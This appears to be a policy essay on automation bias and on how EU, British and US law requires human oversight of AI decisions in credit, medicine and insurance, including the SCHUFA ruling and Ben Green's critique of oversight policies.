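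In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so they infer that lawmakers worried more about people wrongly following an AI's recommendation than wrongly rejecting it. A provider might therefore protect itself by encouraging users to override the AI's recommendations. The extra mistakes would harm the hospital or bank and its patients or customers. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians rejected about 12 good alerts for every bad one, a problem that the duty to prevent automation bias does not address.

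The hospital or bank that uses the system is its "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They control workload and training, which affect automation bias as much as the screen design, which the provider controls. However, only the article addressed to providers mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the provider's duty wherever they control the causes of the bias.

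In practice, firms may offer much less than this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams assume an organisational chart proves they have arranged human oversight. A chart shows that a reviewer exists, but not whether they have ever corrected anything.

### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet a provider's duty on automation bias. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not complied. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, so no court has applied them.

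Experiments support the stricter reading. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Warnings also did not stop an AI from misleading the clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments.

Proving a breach would still be hard. A single wrong approval can't establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps would show that a doctor signed dozens of denials in a few seconds, but not that the three people at Citibank misunderstood the payment they looked at.

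The logs may also be deleted too soon, because loan defaults and missed cancers can take more than a year to emerge. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not later calculate a catch rate. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which arguably means longer storage in such cases. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

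Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They propose instead that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research. Testing may cost less than they fear, since planting about 100 errors a year would give a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. The estimate would not show whether automation bias caused the misses, but a missed error can harm a patient whatever its cause.

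### Which duties apply, and when

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

| Type of system | Example | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Scoring people who apply for credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

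Older systems may remain exempt for longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act covers systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, and that systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

Article 14 might never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* says the revision would exempt these devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission adopt specific rules for them later. The Omnibus left them in the high-risk category, and Taylor Wessing expects the device revision to settle the overlap between the Act and device law (*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). Calea Europeană's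 *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but also wants rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in health institutions.

Under the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, and providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. The exemption matters less for consumer credit scoring, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

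The Act is also limited to software that meets its definition of AI. The German lenders' traffic lights may fall outside that definition because they apply rules that managers wrote. Data protection law doesn't make this distinction.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

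In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal (SCHUFA, C-634/21). In that case, a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, Schufa explained its method only in general terms, claiming trade secrecy for the rest. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

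The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant could otherwise get no explanation of the score, because the lender often can't give one and the agency would not have to. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that even if a firm satisfies Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with trained overseers who have the authority to reject the AI's recommendation, the outcome could still count as an automated decision under the GDPR.

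The test is how much the score influences the lender. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal for almost all consumer loans. That finding shows how often lenders' decisions agree with the score, but an officer who studied every file independently would also refuse most applicants with poor scores if the scores were accurate. A lender could measure influence better by having officers decide a random sample of applications without the score.

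Reducing the score's influence would not necessarily improve the decisions. An officer who approved one in ten refusals at random would draw less strongly on the score but make more mistakes. Weak influence does not guarantee fairness either. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, bankers and recruiters followed a discriminatory AI only slightly more often than chance, yet it still reversed their tendency to favour women.

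### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what does and doesn't count.

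The same Act now lets a firm fully automate most kinds of significant decision if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore involve an officer in every decision or provide one only on request.

Review on request has an advantage over routine confirmation, because the applicant can give the reviewer information the system didn't have. The German couple living on a severance payment could have explained where their money came from. But most people may never ask for a review, just as few US patients appeal insurers' denials, so such reviews may miss nearly all the errors even if the reviewer decides every case correctly.

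The word "meaningful" rules out a signature that could not have changed the decision. It sets no minimum for how often the reviewer must be right, and a firm could not show how often its reviewer is right with an override rate alone.

### American rules for clinicians and insurers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so tools for mammograms and chest X-rays are still regulated as devices.

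The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption depends on whether the software lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so a developer can qualify without showing that clinicians do review it or that they catch errors when they do. The physicians in Qazi's study could read ChatGPT's reasoning and had been trained to evaluate it, but flawed advice still misled them.

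Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide for an insurer that care is not medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so it applies even to a simple list that matches tests with diagnoses.

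A doctor who denied claims without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would break this rule, but one who opened every file and still confirmed every wrong denial might not. SB 1120 also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and improve accuracy, which comes closer to requiring evidence than anything in the FDA exemption. But an insurer could measure its tools' performance thoroughly without learning how many errors its doctors catch.

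### What financial supervisors add

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial law. Whether a bank has to measure its reviewers therefore depends largely on its financial supervisor. The European Banking Authority reported in November 2025 finding no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, which suggests that it saw little need for a separate system of rules.

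Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a firm. A supervisor could use these rules to ask for catch rates and false-override rates, but the general duty to manage risk does not specify either.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

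Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies permit risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. People are unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The condition therefore fails to prevent the harms that justified it.
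4. It nevertheless makes the algorithms look safe, and so legitimises flawed systems.
5. It also lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the people doing the overseeing.

The second premise is too strong if it means that human review never works. Clinicians in the knee study reduced the error rate from about 9% to 3.6%. But the share of errors that reviewers catch varies so much between tasks that a policymaker can't assume it will be high, and a weaker premise is enough for Green's argument. If nobody checks whether the reviewers can do the job, the condition gives no assurance that they do it.

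The experiment at a German savings bank gives the fourth premise some support, since customers followed identical advice more often when they believed a banker had been involved. It is less clear that governments would reject flawed algorithms if they couldn't appeal to human oversight, because some might use them with no reviewer at all.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. This would reverse the usual order, in which an institution appoints reviewers and may find out years later what they missed.

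### What a reviewer offers besides catching errors

Green's critics can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) describe two others in *Better together*: a person can bear legal and moral responsibility, which an AI cannot, and can respond with empathy to unusual circumstances. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability and offers extra time instead of applying the usual standard. Having a reviewer may also give people someone to take their objections to.

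These are good reasons to have a person somewhere in the process, but they don't all support final confirmation. The teacher can help because she talks to the student, but a reviewer who sees only a score and a button can't talk to the person affected. An objection is useful only if it reaches someone willing to reconsider, and Nicholas van Terheyden found such a person only outside Cigna.

Accountability is the most difficult part of the reply because it can turn into the blame-shifting that Green describes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators protect the technological system instead, by taking the blame when it fails even though they had little control over it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash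 of Air France Flight 447.

Corrêa and colleagues argue that liability compensates victims and deters carelessness. But it can deter only mistakes that the reviewer could have avoided. Punishing a radiologist for missing a faint tumour won't make such tumours easier to see, and may lead her to recall many more healthy women. If a bank punishes staff for overriding its model, they will probably approve more of its errors. In signal detection terms, blame mostly moves the reviewer's threshold for overriding the AI without improving their ability to tell its correct recommendations from its errors.

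The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring deployers to give overseers authority, support and training. But Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly achieves the aims of oversight, in part because it gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange it. Britain's regime for senior managers places some responsibility higher up, with people who can change a reviewer's workload or withdraw a bad model, which a loan officer with ninety seconds for each file cannot do.
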